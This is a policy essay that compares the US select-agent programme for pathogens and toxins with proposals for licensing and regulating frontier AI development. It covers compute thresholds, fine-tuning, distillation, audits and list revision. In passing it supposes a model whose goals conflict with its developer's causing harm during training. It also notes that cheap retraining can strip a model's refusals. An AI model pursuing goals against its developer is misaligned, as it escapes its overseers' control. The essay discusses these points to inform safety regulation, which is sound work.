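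The anthrax shipments were a failure of inactivation, the process of killing a pathogen so that others can study it safely. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knows how many times inactivation failed between 2003 and 2015. Other exposures leave no record. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes laboratory workers whose past infections went unnoticed until routine blood tests revealed them.

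It is also hard to judge how strictly the programme enforces its rules. In 2024, it did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one institution for investigation over its inventory and records. Anderson-Samways and Acharya, using GAO's figures, cite ten suspensions and revocations from 2003 to 2016. That is about 3% of the institutions registered in 2016, but probably a lower share of all those registered during the 14 years, since others had registered and left. A low number could mean that laboratories comply, that inspectors persuade them to improve before a suspension becomes necessary, or that inspectors are lenient.

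Bjork and Sosin (2017) examined about 2,250 violations and found that unannounced inspections uncovered more high-risk violations than announced ones, which suggests that inspectors miss some problems when laboratories know they are coming. Two former officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that laboratories tidy up before a scheduled visit. However, the programme sometimes inspects without notice after an accident or when a laboratory has left earlier problems unresolved, so unannounced inspections may find more violations partly because the laboratories are worse.

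In 2017, GAO found that the programme was not fully independent, since CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories that it regulates. GAO also found that the programme had not assessed which activities were most dangerous, so it could not be sure that inspectors were concentrating on them. CDC and the department now lead inspections of each other's laboratories, and the programme schedules inspections using scores for each institution's size, agents and past compliance. GAO has closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented, though that does not necessarily mean that laboratories became safer.

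### Costs to research

In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of researchers said that the rules affected their ability to work with colleagues in the United States and abroad, and about 40% had spent research money on required security upgrades. But these surveys were done soon after the rules took effect, and Morse's review found contradictory evidence on whether the programme has held back innovation.

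Approval delays are easier to document. A former CDC official who now has a senior post at a high-containment laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one of her researchers expected to wait a year for approval. In 2024, the programme approved an application it had received in 2019 and received only three new ones. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions withdrew, and the three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents.

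The falling number of institutions doesn't show whether the programme is too burdensome. If a laboratory gives up plague samples it rarely used, there is one fewer place to steal them from. But the public loses out if paperwork deters a vaccine researcher from starting a useful project, and no statistics record that loss. One former inspector said that a professor of infectious diseases at her institution avoided select agents because of the paperwork.

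### The argument for licensing AI development

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, makes the most direct use of the select-agent programme as a precedent for AI. The paper cites the programme as an unusual example of safety rules that apply during research and development, not only when a company sells a product. Anderljung and colleagues think AI needs such rules because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its developer releases it. More speculatively, a model whose goals conflict with its developer's could cause harm during training.

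Anderson-Samways and Acharya developed this into an argument for licensing. They point out that select-agent registration is in effect a licence, because a laboratory needs it before starting work and can lose it for unsafe practices. Laboratories that handle only less dangerous microbes do not need one. An AI licence could likewise cover only the riskiest development and exempt most companies.

They drew two other encouraging lessons. The government can hire inspectors who understand a technical field, provided the inspectors receive continuing training and outside advice. Checklists also work well for known hazards with known precautions, because they help even experts remember every step and let inspectors filter out cases that plainly pose little risk.

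Anderson-Samways and Acharya draw their negative lessons from how the programme handles new hazards. The programme was mainly a reaction to terrorism with existing pathogens, and it does little about new ones that someone might engineer. They therefore recommend that AI rules include case-by-case risk assessment and try to anticipate new dangers. But they accept that such assessments are unreliable when experts disagree about what a future model could do. In that case, they suggest slowing or pausing development, using several independent safeguards, and investing more in safety research.

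The positive case rests partly on a comparison with the period before the programme, which the study describes as having no national rules on the use of select agents. Two of its interviewees also thought there were no rules on transfers. But federal rules on transfers took effect in 1997, six years before the current system. The fair comparison is therefore between rules that covered only transfers and rules that also cover possession and use. The difference is still important, but smaller than the study describes.

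We also lack a good way to measure what the programme prevented. Accident counts from before and after 2003 are hard to compare because laboratories had much less reason to report accidents before then. It is also hard to compare select agents with similar unlisted pathogens, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, because laboratories that hold those have no equivalent duty to report. Deliberate attacks are so rare that their absence after 2001 is only weak evidence that the programme prevented any. The evidence shows that the government can run a licensing system for a few hundred institutions and stop some unsafe ones from working, but not how much safer this has made the public.

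The precedent also fits some stages of AI development better than others. When the university applies to study plague, everyone already knows what plague does. The hazard exists before the research begins, and one of Anderson-Samways and Acharya's interviewees gave this as the reason to regulate the research. A company that starts to train a model has not yet created the hazard, and may not know which abilities the model will have. The programme regulates research *with* listed agents but, apart from a few restricted experiments, does not regulate research that might create a new one.

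The select-agent programme is a strong precedent for regulating a finished model that a company keeps for internal use, but a weaker one for regulating the decision to train it. A training licence would need a trigger that officials can apply in advance, such as a compute threshold, and the programme offers no experience with one.

### Duties that AI rules could adopt

Registration is the easiest duty to adopt. In 2002, Congress gave everyone who already held a listed agent 90 days to notify the government. A law could require the same of developers that hold models above some threshold, and officials could build a registry from these notices. The registry might record who developed each model, where the developer keeps the weights, which employees can copy them, and which other companies hold a copy.

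The AI Act already provides part of such a registry by requiring providers to notify the European Commission of models with systemic risk. But officials learn mainly that a model exists, whereas the select-agent database also covers people and places. An AI registry with this much detail would need similar secrecy, because a list of where companies store their most capable models would help a thief. The select-agent programme's annual reports suggest a workable compromise, in which the regulator holds the details and publishes only totals.

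A law could also require each developer to name a responsible official. At a large company, the security, testing and product release teams may each hold part of the responsibility for safety, so a regulator with an urgent question may not know whom to ask. Giving one named person a legal duty would fix this with little added burden. That person would need enough authority to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and enough technical knowledge to know when to do so. One of Anderson-Samways and Acharya's interviewees said the programme prefers responsible officials who know the laboratory's daily work.

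Duties on possession would fill a larger gap. A laboratory has to protect a vial of plague even if no one ever opens it. A similar rule would require a developer to protect a dangerous model from the day training ends, even if the developer never sells access. It could also require background checks for staff who can copy the weights. The select-agent programme checks thousands of people and refused between 10 and 30 a year from 2015 to 2024, so such checks need not exclude many. But as with pathogens, they would miss a malicious employee with a clean record, so a company would still have to watch for unusual access.

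Reporting rules for AI models would need new definitions. Theft could mean an unauthorised copy of the weights, loss could mean failing to account for an authorised copy, and release could mean that a model under test had reached systems outside its test environment. The more important lesson is that the threshold for reporting should be low. California's SB 53 requires reports of serious incidents. The select-agent programme also receives reports of torn gloves and dropped tubes, which usually harm nobody but can show which precautions are failing.

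### Copies, open models and staff

Some of these duties would work less well for AI. Counting vials has never been a complete defence against the theft of pathogens, because a thief can grow more from a tiny sample. But the thief still has to enter the building, carry the sample away and keep it alive. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them perfectly, and a thief can do this from another country and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Instead of counting copies, a developer would have to monitor access to the weights and large transfers of data out of its systems.

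Suspension is also less useful for AI models after a theft. If inspectors find a laboratory unsafe, they can order it to stop work and destroy its agents or transfer them elsewhere. An AI regulator could stop a company from running its own copy of a model, but that would not affect stolen copies.

A duty to register possession would be hardest to enforce for models with published weights. The select-agent system can track possession because only a few hundred institutions want to hold these agents. Thousands or millions of people may download a popular open model, and many would not know that a later law required them to register. Enforcing such a law would mean searching private computers for a file that its owner can easily rename or hide.

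A licensing rule for open models would therefore have to apply before the developer publishes the weights. This makes the initial listing decision much more important than it is for pathogens. The government can list an overlooked microbe later, write to the laboratories that hold it and require them to register. If it lists a model two years after publication, it may be able to regulate large companies that run it on their servers, but not everyone else. Supporters of open models would reply that publication lets outside researchers find faults and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. These benefits are real, and the select-agent statute recognises a similar one by requiring that agents stay available for research. But a laboratory can share a pathogen with one other registered laboratory at a time, whereas a developer who publishes weights can't limit who downloads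 them.

Money could partly solve the problem of staffing an AI inspectorate. Few companies train the most capable models, so it might need to visit only a handful of sites. However, the visits would be difficult, and the companies would compete with it for the same experts. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that the government may find biologists easier to hire than AI experts because it already funds much of biology and runs important laboratories, and because the pay gap is probably smaller.

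Select-agent laboratories seek approval before they change a project, and a few hundred institutions generated almost a thousand reviews in one year. AI developers may adjust a model, its tools and its safeguards every week. If every change needed approval, either the regulator would fall behind or companies would have to slow down considerably. A more practical rule would require approval only for large changes, such as a new model or new access to laboratory equipment, and have developers record the rest for inspectors to check later.

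### Audits under Illinois' SB 315

Illinois' SB 315 relies on private audits of frontier developers, whereas the select-agent programme uses government inspectors. Private auditors could ease the staff shortage because their firms can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies. They would also be less affected by public budget problems. When federal funding lapsed for 43 days in autumn 2025, the select-agent programme had to limit its operations. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's summary of its 2025 inspection reports, 19 of the 164 reports it issued that year were late as a result. It had issued every report on time in the previous three years.

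The main objection is that if a developer can choose and pay its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that would cost it the next contract. Government inspectors are not necessarily independent either, as GAO found with CDC and the Department of Agriculture, but those agencies could solve much of the problem by inspecting each other's laboratories. Illinois could reduce the conflict by having a public body assign auditors or by requiring companies to change them every few years.

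An audit is also only as demanding as the standard it applies. AI has no equivalent of the biosafety manual, so auditors might only check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and could truthfully report full compliance with a weak one. They would need the power to question the framework itself, and some agreed guidance to support their judgement.

Auditors who make an appointment would have the same difficulty as inspectors who announce their visits, because a developer could organise its records and restrict access for a week. Advance notice matters less for tests of a model's abilities, since a company can't quickly change what a model can do, but it matters a great deal for security, where auditors need to know what staff do on an ordinary day.

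The largest difference is what happens after an inspection or audit finds a problem. The select-agent programme can suspend a laboratory's registration at once, and the laboratory has to stop work. An AI auditor can only report the problem, and somebody else must have the authority to act on it. If the developer does not need a licence, officials cannot suspend one and may have to take the company to court while the model remains in use.

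Outside experts can still supplement the work of inspectors and companies. In 2015, the US health department recommended considering independent tests of select-agent material, after the Army's Dugway laboratory had shipped anthrax that its own tests showed was unsafe. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that the laboratory might have found an outsider's results harder to ignore. They conclude that third parties should advise inspectors and check their findings, but doubt that third parties should replace inspectors. A state that followed this advice would keep the private audits and add a small public office that could read them in full, visit developers without warning, and order them to stop.

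## What a listing covers

The current select-agent list has 63 entries, most of them names of organisms or toxins. Laboratories keep particular strains, pieces of DNA and small amounts of powder, so the rules have to specify which of these count. Section 73.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations does this for agents that mainly threaten people. Section 73.4 covers "overlap" agents, such as anthrax and Nipah virus, which also threaten animals. AI laws have a similar problem when someone retrains a model or uses it to build a smaller one.

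### Genetic material and natural sources

A listing covers more than the organism itself. It also covers genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, even if nobody has made a virus from it. Otherwise, someone could hold the virus's complete genome without being regulated, because they would not have the virus itself. The same rule applies to genetic material that encodes a working form of a listed toxin, if a cell or a laboratory system can make the toxin from it. A listed agent also stays on the list after genetic modification.

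Even detailed rules leave questions open about what they cover. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024), a collection of its notices to laboratories, mentions a separate legal interpretation of whether the rule for toxin genes covers messenger RNA, the short-lived copy of a gene that cells use to make proteins.

Other provisions narrow the list. They exclude an agent in its natural environment unless someone has deliberately introduced, cultivated, collected or extracted it. Ricin that is still in castor beans, for example, is not subject to the rules. Dead organisms are also excluded, but a laboratory that kills a select agent to study it must use a validated method and confirm with a test that nothing survived.

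Some exclusions depend on what the laboratory can prove. Clade II monkeypox virus, the milder of the virus's two main branches, is excluded only if the laboratory can identify it as clade II. A laboratory that doesn't know which clade it has must treat the sample as a select agent.

### Weakened strains

Researchers often weaken a pathogen to make a vaccine or to study it more safely. A weakened strain has the same species name as the original, so a list of names would cover both. The regulations let a laboratory ask for an exclusion if it can show that the strain, or a modified toxin, does not pose a severe threat to public health.

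A committee of scientists from several federal agencies reviews each request to exclude a weakened strain or toxin. Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues, in *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, counted 79 requests between 2003 and 2017, of which CDC approved 60 and denied 19. Universities made 80% of the requests but were only about a third of registered institutions. CDC most often denied a request because there was too little evidence that the strain or toxin was weak enough.

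The committee considers how the strain behaves in people or animals, which genetic changes weakened it, how often it regains its strength, and how hard it would be for someone to restore that strength deliberately. For example, the programme excludes all plague strains that lack a particular piece of DNA, because they cannot recover from the loss.

In *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists*, Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) criticise the programme for deciding exclusions case by case, without clear guidelines for excluding strains automatically. Clearer rules would save time where many strains share the same weakness. In 2017, 13 of the 15 exclusion requests concerned related bacteria missing the same gene, and CDC approved all 13. But automatic exclusion would be risky for a strain whose weakness nobody understands.

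A weakened strain can also stay on the list under fewer requirements. The Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025) lists the anthrax bacterium in Tier 1 and its Pasteur strain separately, outside Tier 1. Laboratories that hold the Pasteur strain must still register, but they don't have to meet the extra Tier 1 security requirements.

An exclusion does not expire, but if someone manipulates an excluded strain in a way that "restores or enhances its virulence", the resulting strain is a select agent.

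Junín virus is a select agent, but its vaccine strain, Candid No. 1, has been excluded since 7 February 2003. On 26 December 2024, CDC announced that versions of Candid No. 1 with certain mutations were more virulent. The Federal Select Agent Program considers those versions select agents. CDC did not have to add them to the list, because the existing rule already covered any version with increased virulence. The original vaccine strain is still excluded.

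The rule depends on the result of a manipulation, not on the researcher's intention. This closes a loophole, but a careful scientist who alters an excluded strain for an unrelated reason may not know whether it has become more dangerous until they test it. By then, they may already hold a select agent without permission. CDC settled the question for the mutations named in its announcement, but researchers who make other changes still have to judge the risk themselves.

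### Toxin amounts

The regulations exclude toxins below a certain weight because toxins, unlike bacteria, don't reproduce. The limit is 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxins, 1,000 milligrams for ricin and 10,000 milligrams for T-2 toxin.

Each limit applies to the total amount that a lead researcher, doctor, vet, manufacturer or distributor controls at any time. Dividing the toxin between vials does not change the total, but two lead researchers at the same university each have their own limit.

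Before transferring any toxin, holders below the limit must still identify the recipient, establish that the recipient has a legitimate need, and record both. They must also report suspicious activity. A buyer who wanted to collect many small amounts would therefore have to convince each seller of a legitimate need.

Pillai, West and colleagues (2022), in *The development and use of decision support framework for informing selection*, describe one way to derive such limits. They started with the dose that kills half of those exposed, or the dose that makes half of them ill. They then modelled how many people an attacker could expose to that dose with a given amount of toxin. They proposed limits at which an attack would expose no more than 10 people through the air or 100 by mouth. Their scenarios were close to the worst case, so a real attack would probably expose fewer people to those doses.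 The method's main weakness is that, for some toxins, nobody has published a dose for the relevant route of exposure.

The limit for one class of conotoxins, poisons from the venom of marine cone snails, rose from 100 to 200 milligrams on 16 January 2025, although the toxins had not become less dangerous. In its 2024 proposal, CDC explained that their lethal doses were comparable to those of regulated toxins with much higher limits. CDC based the new figure on a Department of Homeland Security model and acknowledged that it had accidentally left the increase out of an earlier proposal. It kept the toxins on the list, partly because modern methods have made them easier to synthesise.

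A list can also define toxins by their structure rather than by name. The entry for conotoxins describes a pattern of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and lets some positions in the pattern vary, so a toxin changed at one of those positions is still listed.

### The 85% rule for smallpox

A numerical definition can cause problems if the number does not measure danger. In 2004, Congress made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to possess the smallpox virus, known as variola, without the health department's authority. The statute, 18 U.S.C. 175c, defines variola virus as any virus that can cause smallpox in people, or "any derivative of the variola major virus" whose genes include more than 85% of the sequence of either variola major or variola minor, the two forms of the virus.

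The second part of the definition worried scientists who worked with related viruses, including cowpox, which Edward Jenner used as a vaccine in the 1790s, and vaccinia, which later replaced it. Experts disagreed about how to calculate the percentage, and at least one method might have put some of these viruses above 85%. They also disagreed about whether any of the viruses had evolved from variola, which could have made them "derivatives". The law therefore appeared to threaten research on smallpox vaccines.

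In 2006, the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended repealing the section because scientists could not meaningfully define an agent by sequence similarity alone. Congress left it in place. The health department then asked the Justice Department what the definition meant.

The Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) concluded that a virus meets the second part of the definition only if it shares more than 85% of the sequence and is also a derivative. The office took "derivative" to mean something that people had made from variola major or its components. Cowpox and vaccinia occur naturally, so they are outside the definition however similar they are.

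The office had good reasons for this reading. The statute prohibits people from producing, engineering or synthesising the virus, which suggests that Congress had laboratory products in mind. Congress had also described its targets as weapons with no legitimate private use, whereas vaccinia is used to make vaccines. The office added that even under the broadest reading, nobody working with the animal viruses at the time could have been convicted, because the crime requires knowledge and nobody knew of a virus that had evolved from variola.

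This probably reassured researchers, but a Justice Department opinion does not bind the courts, and the wording that caused the alarm remained in the statute. The 85% similarity figure alone does not distinguish a vaccine from a weapon, and the interpretation works because it also considers origin.

### Species names

The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) reports the advisory board's concern that natural variation and genetic engineering make it unclear which organisms any list based on species names covers, so a name can cover too much or too little.

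Some entries cover organisms that differ greatly in danger. The entry "Ebolavirus", for example, covers six related viruses. One of them, Reston virus, has infected people but is not known to have made any of them ill.

Listing organisms by species name can also leave out a dangerous strain. Most strains of *Bacillus cereus*, a common soil bacterium, are of little concern to biosecurity officials. But in 2010, scientists identified a strain that causes a disease like anthrax, because it carries two pieces of DNA similar to those that make the anthrax bacterium dangerous. Millett and colleagues note that the strain was not added to the select-agent list until 2016.

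Laboratories can lose track of what they hold when names change. Since 2003, CDC has received at least 100 reports from institutions that discovered select agents or toxins they were not registered to possess. Departed staff had left many of these samples behind, and some were labeled with obsolete names. The select-agent list now has a footnote that directs laboratories to a website with current and historical names. *A critique of the use of species and below-species taxonomic terms* describes the names in Britain's list of pathogens as often wrong.

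Uncertainty about the list has also led scientists to destroy research material. One investigator destroyed a collection because it was unclear whether the list included Newcastle disease virus, which infects birds. Another destroyed an anthrax strain that lacked its protective capsule, unsure whether a strain weakened in this way was a select agent. Elsewhere, officials wanted to transfer a large collection to another institution but ran out of time. The investigators' uncertainty was about which species were listed and which variants counted, not just where one species ends and another begins.

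No one can say how much useful research these losses prevented, and too few cases are documented to show how common they were. But old samples can be irreplaceable, for example if they come from an outbreak that ended decades ago. The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman argue that lists of this kind could paradoxically make a country more vulnerable to attacks and epidemics.

Millett and colleagues want to keep lists of names, which they consider an excellent way to control access to whole organisms. They suggest linking each entry to an identification number in a taxonomic database, so that a laboratory can look up exactly which viruses the entry covers. This would reduce confusion over names, but the number would not show whether a particular strain had lost its virulence.

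### Compute thresholds for AI models

The main AI laws rely on training compute rather than naming models. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The thresholds also have different legal effects. The EU's only creates a presumption, whereas California's is part of the definition of a frontier model. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside California's definition, even if it is more capable than one trained with 11 × 10²⁵.

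A compute threshold avoids some of the problems with species names. A developer cannot escape it by renaming a model, and it covers new models without anyone adding them to a list. But lawmakers still have to decide what happens when someone changes a model.

### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Fine-tuning is extra training on an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original training. Under California's SB 53, a model's compute total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes, so a company cannot avoid the law by calling the last part of its training a modification.

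SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it has itself used or intends to use. A small outside company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it slightly would therefore probably have no duties as a frontier developer, even if its changes made the model more dangerous.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines address outside companies that modify a model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and otherwise 10²³, the Commission's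 guide for what counts as a general-purpose model.

| Original model | Compute used for the modification | A third of the relevant figure | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²² | 10²⁵ | No |
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | 5 × 10²⁴ | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Unknown, without systemic risk | 10²² | About 3.3 × 10²² | No |

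The company in the first row has used a thousandth of the compute that would make it a provider. Exempting it is sensible if it has taught the model to write in the style of a law firm. Without a minimum, thousands of small businesses could take on the duties of an AI developer for changes that hardly affect the risk.

The rule works less well when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose five companies each add 20% of the original compute. The final model has had twice as much training as the original, but no single modification exceeds a third of the original compute. The toxin rules avoid one version of this problem by counting everything a person controls at any time. An AI rule could count all the training since the last version a provider had assessed, although companies would then have to pass accurate records to one another.

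Distillation is harder to cover with a compute threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student can learn much of what the teacher does with a fraction of the compute. If the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the student took 10²⁴, only the teacher is above the three thresholds.

The AI Act's preamble partly deals with this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. But generating a teacher's answers usually takes much less compute than training the teacher, so the student's total may still be low. California's SB 53 does not mention distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 brought much of the act's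 wording closer to SB 53's.

New York's original approach to distillation resembles the select-agent rule on toxin genes. If someone moves the gene for a listed toxin into a harmless bacterium, the gene is still regulated as long as the bacterium can make the toxin. A rule on distillation likewise applies when an ability passes from one model to another. But a student model may learn only harmless skills, such as translation, so a good rule would also require evidence that it had learned dangerous ones.

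### Cheap changes to a model in a lower tier

A developer may want a lower tier for a model because it refuses dangerous requests, or because its training data left out dangerous material. Further training can undo either safeguard. Someone with the right data can restore at least some of the abilities that a developer left out, as researchers did when they retrained the genome model Evo 2 on human viruses. Training a model to stop refusing can be even easier, because the model already has the knowledge.

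Such a change could undo the basis for a lower tier, as a mutation did for some versions of Candid No. 1, and could use far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission's underlying test could still cover the change, because a significant increase in risk also matters. But a company that relied only on the one-third guide would conclude that it had no new duties.

Before the select-agent programme excludes a strain, its committee asks how difficult it would be to restore the strain's virulence. An AI regulator could similarly require testers to spend a fixed amount of time and money trying to restore a model's missing abilities or remove its refusals before the model received a lower tier. If they succeeded with little time and money, the regulator would classify the model by what it could do afterwards.

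This test matters most for models with published weights, because anyone can retrain them. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can either refuse to offer fine-tuning or check the results, so a lower tier could be reasonable while those controls work. The tier would have to change if the company published the weights or someone stole them.

AI laws could also copy the rule that a strain loses its exclusion if someone makes it more dangerous. Most fine-tuning improves a model at something, so a rule that covered any improvement would include the law firm's writing assistant. The rule would have to name the dangerous abilities it covers, such as help with biological weapons, and a small company might not be able to test for them safely.

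Such a rule would help against companies that openly offer a retrained model to customers, but it would do little about anonymous copies already in circulation. This is another reason to assess likely modifications before publishing a model.

### Compute and toxin quantity

A compute threshold and a toxin limit both turn a gradual increase in danger into a number that an inspector can check, but a toxin's weight is much more closely related to harm than compute is. If a lethal dose of an imaginary toxin is 2 milligrams, 100 milligrams contain at most 50 lethal doses and 200 milligrams contain at most 100. Doubling the amount doubles the maximum, even though an attacker would probably waste most of the toxin.

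No such calculation exists for compute. Doubling a model's training compute usually makes it more capable, but not twice as dangerous, and the effect depends on the data and training methods. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can also have very different abilities, for example if one learned mostly from biology papers and the other from recordings of speech.

Milligrams measure how much toxin someone has, whereas training compute measures the computation used to make a model. That figure does not change when the owner makes a thousand copies, and it does not include the extra compute that users can use to get better answers from the finished model.

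Compute also becomes a less reliable guide over time. The lethal dose of a toxin stays the same from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a particular ability halves every year. An ability that first required 10²⁵ operations would need 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later, an eighth of the EU threshold. A new model with that ability could then go uncovered unless officials lowered the threshold or designated the model individually.

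Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the newest abilities usually appear first in models trained with very large amounts of compute, so a threshold can direct officials to the right companies before anyone knows exactly what a new model can do. Before training starts, developers can also estimate how much compute a model will use, but they cannot reliably estimate its abilities. Anderson-Samways and Acharya observe that tiers work best when standard criteria can easily separate the categories, and a number of operations is one of the easiest criteria to apply.

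This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models officials should examine first, but a weaker one for ignoring models below the threshold, because models trained with less compute may acquire the same abilities within a few years. The toxin rules are a useful compromise. A researcher with half a milligram of botulinum toxin does not have to register but still has to check the recipient before giving it to anyone else. A developer below the compute threshold could similarly have a few light duties, such as running a short test for the most dangerous abilities before publishing a model's weights.

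## How lists and thresholds are revised

Pathogen lists and compute thresholds both go out of date, so the laws that create them usually make someone responsible for revising them. Congress requires the health and agriculture departments to review and republish their select-agent lists at least every two years. The latest revision took effect almost five years after the first request for comments.

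### The two-year review

CDC assesses each agent on more factors than the statute names, including how well it survives in the air, how easily someone could produce or alter it, how hard it would be to clean up, and how much strain an outbreak would put on hospitals. A committee of scientists from several federal agencies advises on changes to the list.

The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs the agriculture department's half of the programme. Since 2018, it has also had to consider whether listing an agent would seriously hold back research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. The health department's statute does not require this, although the secretary may consider other factors.

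The deadline has not produced a new list every two years. The previous review ended with a final rule in January 2017, and the next final rules came out in December 2024. In its final rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), APHIS notes that it started the review within two years of completing the last one. On that reading, a department can meet the deadline by starting on time, however long it takes to finish. This is a generous interpretation of a duty to "review and republish", but the statute sets no penalty for being late.

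### The revision of 2020 to 2025

The revision began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks for views before deciding what to propose. The table shows CDC's main steps. The dates of the White House review come from a blog post, *OMB Approves CDC Final Rule on Select Agents and Toxins Update* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2024).

| Date | Step | Months since the notice |
|---|---|---|
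| 17 March 2020 | CDC publishes the advance notice | 0 |
| 12 June to 11 December 2020 | The advisory committee meets seven times | 3 to 9 |
| 30 January 2024 | CDC publishes its proposal | 46 |
| 1 April 2024 | Comments close | 48 |
| 3 October 2024 | CDC sends the final rule to the White House for review | 55 |
| 6 December 2024 | The White House announces its approval | 57 |
| 17 December 2024 | CDC publishes the final rule | 57 |
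| 16 January 2025 | The rule takes effect | 58 |

Most of this time passed between the committee's last meeting and the proposal, a gap of more than three years. Public comment and expert advice took up little of it. CDC was also responding to the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably explains part of the gap. Without the gap, the same steps would have taken about 20 months.

In the 2020 notice, CDC asked whether to remove several agents, including three species of *Brucella* and the bacteria that cause typhus and Q fever. It also asked whether to add four hantaviruses. It received 335 comments, most about *Brucella*. CDC then proposed to remove only the *Brucella* species and to add nothing. It left out the hantaviruses because they rarely or never spread between people and are hard to grow in a laboratory.

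The changes took effect on schedule, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2025 SA Grams* (2025). The departments removed five agents from the list: the three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus, and *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, a mildew that attacks maize. They also moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1, updated some names, and raised the exclusion limit for conotoxins.

African horse sickness virus shows that an agent can be very deadly and still not belong on the list. One commenter objected to its removal because the virus kills many of the horses it infects, the insects that carry it live in the United States, no vaccine is available there, and importing the right one in an outbreak could take months. APHIS agreed that the disease is life-threatening, but replied that listing under the law depends on whether someone would use the virus as a weapon and what would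 happen if they did. Horses don't catch it from each other, so an attacker would need both the virus and the insects. That reply addresses the risk of an attack but does little to address the concern about vaccine delays.

The Nipah decision was less popular, and nine of the ten people or groups who commented on it to CDC were opposed. Eight of them said that CDC had not explained why Nipah belonged in Tier 1 when other listed Risk Group 4 pathogens did not. CDC replied that Nipah spreads between people, kills an estimated 40% to 100% of patients, can infect at a low dose, and often leaves survivors with neurological damage. These are good reasons to worry about Nipah, but CDC's reply did not compare it with those other pathogens. The change cost little because every institution registered for Nipah already held another Tier 1 agent and had the extra security in place.

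CDC proposed making Nipah virus a Tier 1 agent, but APHIS forgot to propose the same change in its own rules. Because Nipah is on both the HHS and USDA lists, APHIS added the Tier 1 designation in its final rule to match CDC's.

### Proposals that CDC dropped or left unfinished

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* describes two main differences between the 2024 proposal and the final rules. One is that CDC kept the existing entry for monkeypox virus instead of narrowing it to clade I, the more dangerous branch, because common tests do not distinguish the clades.

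CDC had also planned to remove the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1, while leaving the toxin there. It said that the bacteria do not meet the Tier 1 standard, because they are unlikely to cause a disruptive outbreak, and nine of the 14 comments supported the change. But three commenters pointed out that laboratories often have the bacteria and the toxin in the same experiment, and would have to work out which rules applied at each step if the two were in different tiers. CDC accepted this argument and kept both in Tier 1.

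CDC did not decide by counting comments. It overrode nine opponents on Nipah but gave way to three on botulism, whose objection concerned how the rule would work, not how dangerous the bacteria are.

The January 2024 proposals also contained many changes to biosafety and security duties. They included:

- definitions of theft, loss and release
- a duty to report any select agent that someone discovers in an old collection
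- new checks on BSL-3 facilities and on the systems that decontaminate their liquid waste
- clearer rules on inactivation and on restricted experiments, which need specific government approval

Commenters raised legal, practical and policy objections to many of the other proposals. The departments split these proposals off to avoid delaying the list, and promised a second set of final rules.

A final version of those rules still seems to be some way off. The 2024 rules went through White House review before publication, and a White House list of rules awaiting that review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, has entries up to 21 October 2026 but none on select agents from either department. The agriculture department's entry in the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda* (2025) lists the biennial review as completed, which suggests that any second rule would proceed separately.

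On 8 September 2026, CDC asked for comments by 9 November on a standard form for reporting discovered agents, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws. Laboratories now report discoveries on a form meant for thefts, losses and releases, so a separate form should give CDC better information. But the summary still describes the underlying duty to report discoveries as a proposal, nearly three years after CDC first put it forward.

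### The case for removing *Brucella*

*Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, a disease of livestock and wild animals that people usually catch by handling infected animals or consuming their products. They were an obvious choice for a list of potential weapons because the United States developed *Brucella suis* as one of its first biological weapons in the 1950s, and a small dose can infect someone.

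The argument for removal was that brucellosis would make a poor weapon by current standards. It usually resembles flu, responds to antibiotics, and kills only about 1% to 2% of untreated patients. Infected people very rarely pass it on. APHIS added that to cause disease on a large scale, an attacker would need a high concentration of *Brucella abortus*, the species that mainly infects cattle.

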